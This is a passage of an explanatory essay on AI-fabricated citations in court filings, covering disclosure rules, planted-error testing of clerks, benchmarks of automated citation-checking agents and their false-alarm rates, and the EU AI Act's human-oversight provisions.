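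On the day it changed the rule, the court also barred Florida's lower courts from requiring their own AI certificates or disclosures. The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit's *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026) therefore cancelled a local order that had expressly covered proposed orders. The statewide clause applies to documents that a signer files, so it may not cover a proposed order that a lawyer emails to chambers for the judge to sign. The fabrications in *Payne* got into an order that way.

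By contrast, the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) says courts should not make filers disclose AI use. It lets judges adopt a model rule under which an AI user's signature certifies that the signer carefully reviewed the paper and that it contains no fabrications. Certifying the review is sensible, because a signer should know whether it took place. But the signature looks the same as any other, and *Withers* showed that a signature can prove little.

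In *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, Black (2026) considers both rules redundant because lawyers already had to read their sources. She is right about lawyers such as Leslie in *Payne*, who was breaking existing rules. The new wording may help more with self-represented litigants, who are unlikely to know how courts have interpreted the older rules.

Rules that apply only to AI users also have to define what counts as using AI. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* quotes the lawyer Carolyn Elefant, who asked whether considering a program's suggested wording and rejecting it counts. Florida avoids this problem by covering every citation, whether a person or a program wrote it.

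The best evidence on disclosure comes from Canada's Federal Court and suggests that few litigants comply. In late 2023 the court began requiring them to declare AI-generated content. It received almost 28,000 filings in 2024, and "only three or four" contained a declaration, according to National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. If just 1% of the filings had contained AI-generated content, fewer than 2% of those 280 filings would have included the required declaration.

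Chief Justice Paul Crampton of the Federal Court had hoped that a declaration would prompt the other side to check citations more carefully. He said that more than half the people at conferences raise their hands when asked if they use AI (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*). The court's first penalty against a lawyer for failing to disclose was $100. Disclosure rules may also make matters worse if readers take a missing declaration as a sign that nobody used AI.

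### Copies, links and free case law

The lawyer who received that $100 penalty, in *Hussein v. Canada*, revealed his AI use only after the court repeatedly directed him to produce his cases. Mondaq's *Verify and Disclose AI Use* reports that the judge could not find several of them, and that after the last direction the lawyer admitted relying on a research tool built for Canadian immigration lawyers. A similar demand ended Bonar's defence of *Twigg* in *Torres Campos*.

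Courts could require filers to provide a copy of every cited case, or a link to it, from the start. The filer would then have to find each case before anyone else spent time on it. A link to an independent database is safer than a copy, because the excerpts the lawyers produced in *Mata* were fabricated and named real judges. A link shows only that a case exists, so filers could also mark the passage they rely on, which would let a clerk judge a holding from a page or two instead of searching the whole opinion. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors either requirement would prevent.

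Many American litigants could not comply, because no free database is complete. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs and could not find 2,854 of them, about 10%, in CourtListener. About a fifth of the opinions their software did retrieve had no usable text or no page numbers. A fair rule would need an exception for people who can't get the case, or much better public access.

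Canada's experience suggests that free access to case law isn't enough. Anyone can look up a case on CanLII at no charge, but somebody still has to do it, and the Canadian count of decisions involving non-existent cases rose sharply in 2025. Free access may help more when the opposing party has no lawyer or when software does the checking.

### Who drafts and who checks inside the court

Georgia's Supreme Court barred both sides' lawyers from writing the new order in *Payne*, but Land described this as a response to the "unfortunate circumstances" of that case. A general ban on party-drafted orders would have closed the route that fabrications took in *Shahid*, *Payne* and *Grant*. On the earlier assumptions, it would add about nine hours of work for chambers per reasoned order. Some of that work would go to clerks and interns who use AI themselves, as in *CorMedix* and the Mississippi case.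 A less time-consuming rule would let lawyers keep drafting but forbid a judge to sign until someone in chambers had opened every cited case.

Written rules for chambers are easy to adopt, but there is no evidence yet that they reduce errors. The federal judiciary's interim guidance only makes recommendations, and Neals's intern ignored two bans. A rule barring staff from docketing an opinion without a completed cite-check would be harder to ignore, especially if the court's filing system enforced it.

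Bans on AI will also come under pressure as caseloads grow. Canada's Federal Court has promised not to use AI to make judgments without first consulting the public. Crampton told Schmitz that the court was nonetheless exploring AI for bench memos because its clerks were already "maxed out". In early blind tests, judges preferred the AI's memos to the clerks' in almost a quarter of cases.

Naming one person to do the cite-check addresses the failure in *Lacey*, where three lawyers each thought somebody else had done it. The only experimental support comes from Srinivasan and colleagues' study of AI teams, in which naming a safety lead usually helped but sharing the duty did not. A court could ask lawyers to state in every brief who opened the cited cases and when. This would add almost no work, and a false statement would be easier to prove than an inadequate inquiry.

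Everyone else might rely on the named person, so chambers would need its own named checker, who starts from the citations and does not treat the lawyer's statement as evidence.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airport security staff also search for something they almost never find. Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to report the weapon, and the system then shows that it was artificial. It also alerts screeners when they miss one. This makes threats seem less rare and lets managers see how many each screener catches.

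The system resembles the one remedy that reduced misses in Wolfe's laboratory experiments, although that remedy also produced more false alarms.

A court could do the same with citations. In the earlier example, 100 briefs contained 2,500 citations, of which two were fake. If someone planted another 50 fakes in the clerk's working copies, about 2% of the citations would be bad instead of 0.08%. A clerk who caught 40 of the 50 would have a measured catch rate of 80%. With so few planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%, but courts currently have no such figure.

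Planted errors would have to include misquotations and misstated holdings, or they would test only the easiest part of the job. The court would also need a reliable way to remove the errors before an order is signed, because a planted case in a signed order would be worse than the problem the tests were meant to solve. Staff should know that the tests happen, but not when. No court appears to have published a trial of this method.

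### How an automatic checker works

Software can look up every citation, and its checks aren't affected by fatigue or trust in the lawyer who signed the brief. To test how well this works, Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 from 245 federal appeal briefs written before ChatGPT existed and put errors into half of those. The other 300 were AI-written summaries of real cases' holdings, which the researchers compared with the opinions. The full set has 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are bad.

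The checker is an agent, meaning a language model that chooses each action based on the results so far. It first lists the citations, quotations and holdings in the text. It marks each one as correct, hallucinated or pending, and updates the list after every step. It can look up a reference number in CourtListener, search CourtListener's opinions or the web, open an opinion, search inside it and read selected lines. It stops after at most 30 steps.

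In one test, the agent checked a citation to *Walters v. Benedict College*, a real but unpublished decision. CourtListener had no entry for the reference number. The agent then searched the web and found another federal court document that cited the case with the same number, so it marked the citation as correct. A simpler program might have reported the citation as fabricated.

The researchers kept 390 texts for the final test. With GPT-5, the agent found 84.4% of the errors and took 15.3 steps per text on average. Without the tools, GPT-5 found 58.2%. The agent's recall, the share of errors it found, depended on the kind of error:

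| Kind of error | Share that the GPT-5 agent found |
|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% |
| Mismatched name | 100% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% |

The agent did worst on page numbers mainly because free copies often lack them. It found misquotations more reliably than most people would, even though the researchers had changed only a word or two in each.

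Some of its failures had little to do with law. It ran out of steps on 29.5% of the texts, often after repeating searches that had already failed. The median text had only two citations, so checking whole briefs would be much harder.

### Why false alarms multiply

Recall leaves out how often the agent raises a false alarm. Liu and colleagues also report an F1 score of 55.0%, which combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of flags that are real errors:

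F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for precision gives:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

This matches the 40.8% that the researchers report, and it means that about six in ten of the agent's flags were false alarms. Each flag marks a piece of text, such as a reference number or a quotation, not a whole brief.

They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, with the newer model Opus 4.8. It was more cautious, with a precision of 76.1% and a recall of 62.8%. It still found 93.5% of the non-existent cases but only 66.4% of the misrepresented content.

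Neither precision figure would hold in a real court, because about a quarter of the citations in the benchmark are bad. When errors are rarer, a checker has fewer to find but just as many sound citations to flag by mistake. If p is the share of bad citations and f is the number of false flags per sound citation, then:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)f)

The benchmark figures imply an f of about 0.40 for the GPT-5 agent and 0.064 for Claude Code. These are rough estimates, because they assume that the test texts have the same mix of errors as the full set, and one citation can attract several flags. For 100 briefs with 25 citations each, they give:

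| Bad citations among 2,500 | GPT-5 agent: real errors flagged | GPT-5 agent: false alarms | GPT-5 agent: precision | Claude Code: real errors flagged | Claude Code: false alarms | Claude Code: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 625 (25%) | 528 | 750 | 41% | 393 | 120 | 77% |
| 50 (2%) | 42 | 980 | 4% | 31 | 157 | 17% |
| 2 (0.08%) | 1.7 | 999 | 0.2% | 1.3 | 160 | 0.8% |

In chambers, the same clerks who lacked the time to check the citations would have to investigate the flags. If each flag takes 12 minutes, they would spend about two hours per brief on the GPT-5 agent's false alarms and about 19 minutes on Claude Code's. A full human cite-check of the same brief takes five hours, so Claude Code would still save a lot of work for a court that intended to check everything. Both tools would add work for a court that currently checks very little.

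The clerks' attention may be a bigger problem than their time. In the bottom row, fewer than one in 100 of Claude Code's flags is correct. Volunteers in Wolfe's experiments missed 30% of targets when targets were about that rare. If clerks dismissed 30% of the correct flags, Claude Code and the clerks together would catch about 65% of the non-existent cases instead of 93.5%.

Better data would remove some of the false alarms. CourtListener lacked 132 of the correct citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as fabricated, the GPT-5 agent 25.0% and Claude Code about 11%. A checker connected to Westlaw or Lexis should raise fewer false alarms. Courts could also use a plain database lookup to test whether cases exist, and a language model to check the holdings only in the few cases that matter most to the decision.

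### Can newer models judge the holdings?

Several studies have given models the source and tested them on this harder job. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took about 2,750 citations from court opinions and briefs, replaced the cited case in some and changed only the page number in others. The models received the text of the cited page and had to decide whether it supported the claim.

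All 14 model configurations caught at least 93% of the errors in which an unrelated case replaced the correct one. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page on the right topic even if it did not support the claim, a mistake a hurried clerk might also make.

The models that caught the most wrong pages often raised more false alarms. On briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 82.7% of wrong pages and flagged 11.9% of valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 54.0% and flagged 5.4%. Telling the models to verify support on the cited page made them catch more wrong pages but also flag more valid citations. Some of those flags may be correct, because Verma assumed that the original citations were sound, and three legal analysts agreed with the study's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

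Models did much better in *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), which tested them on 3,396 claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court. Each model was given the full opinion and asked to label a claim as supported, contradicted or not found. Gemini 3 Flash was right 97% of the time. On average, the seven models wrongly rejected only 2.2% of supported claims, which would mean far fewer false alarms than in Verma's test.

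The models were worse at rejecting claims that the opinion neither supported nor contradicted. On average, they accepted 15.4% of these, compared with 4.3% of the claims it contradicted. They sometimes relied on information from outside the opinion. For example, one claim described a case as being about leaving the scene of an accident with injuries. The opinion gave only the number of the traffic law, but most models filled in what that law covers and accepted the claim.

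The 97% is probably too high for real briefs. An AI model wrote the test claims, including the supported ones, so they may match the opinions more neatly than lawyers' claims do. Gemini 3 Flash also helped build the test, which may have given it an advantage. But only eight claims were misjudged by all seven models, so different models could catch many of one another's mistakes.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested that idea with newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model read a passage from a court opinion and chose which of several holdings the cited case stood for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, the right answer was "none of these".

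When no holding was right, the six ordinary language models still chose one 38% to 86% of the time. Demir also tested "decision models", which give each option a probability instead of writing text. The most cautious of these chose a wrong holding 30% of the time, but it also answered "none" on 26% of the questions that did have a right answer.

The number of wrong citations fell by half when answers were accepted only if a language model and a decision model agreed. A person had to review the other answers, which added work. Whether that extra work is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review, and Demir knew of no estimate of that for legal research. Most of the language models were small, cheap versions running with little reasoning, so companies' strongest models would probably do better.

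### Laws that rely on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The high-risk category includes systems intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, but not lawyers' drafting tools, so Article 14 does not cover most of the fabrications in court papers.

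The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the group of uses that includes courts. The current start date depends on whether that amendment became law before the original date.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, and overseers are expected to remain aware of it. In the flight simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training people about the bias reduced one kind of error and left the other unchanged, which only partly supports this approach. The Act also requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't set a minimum review time or a share of errors that overseers must catch. Under its strictest rule, which covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical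 features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. This is close to an independent check.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, criticised this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight expected of them. Worse, in his view, the promise of a human check makes faulty systems seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person doing the check. Before adopting a system, he would require an agency to show that the system is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then give the public a say.

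Other scholars accept much of the evidence but want to repair human oversight. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), argues that institutions should assume overseers are fallible and build in safeguards against their mistakes. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), point out that a human may be part of a process for reasons other than catching errors, such as treating people with dignity or having someone to hold responsible. A judge who signs an order serves those purposes even if software checks the citations better. But a legislature that also wants the judge to catch errors has to give the judge the time and tools to do so.

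Green's demand for evidence is strict, but a court could meet it. Before adopting an AI research tool, the court could plant errors in the tool's output, have clerks check it under their normal workload, and publish how many of the errors they caught.
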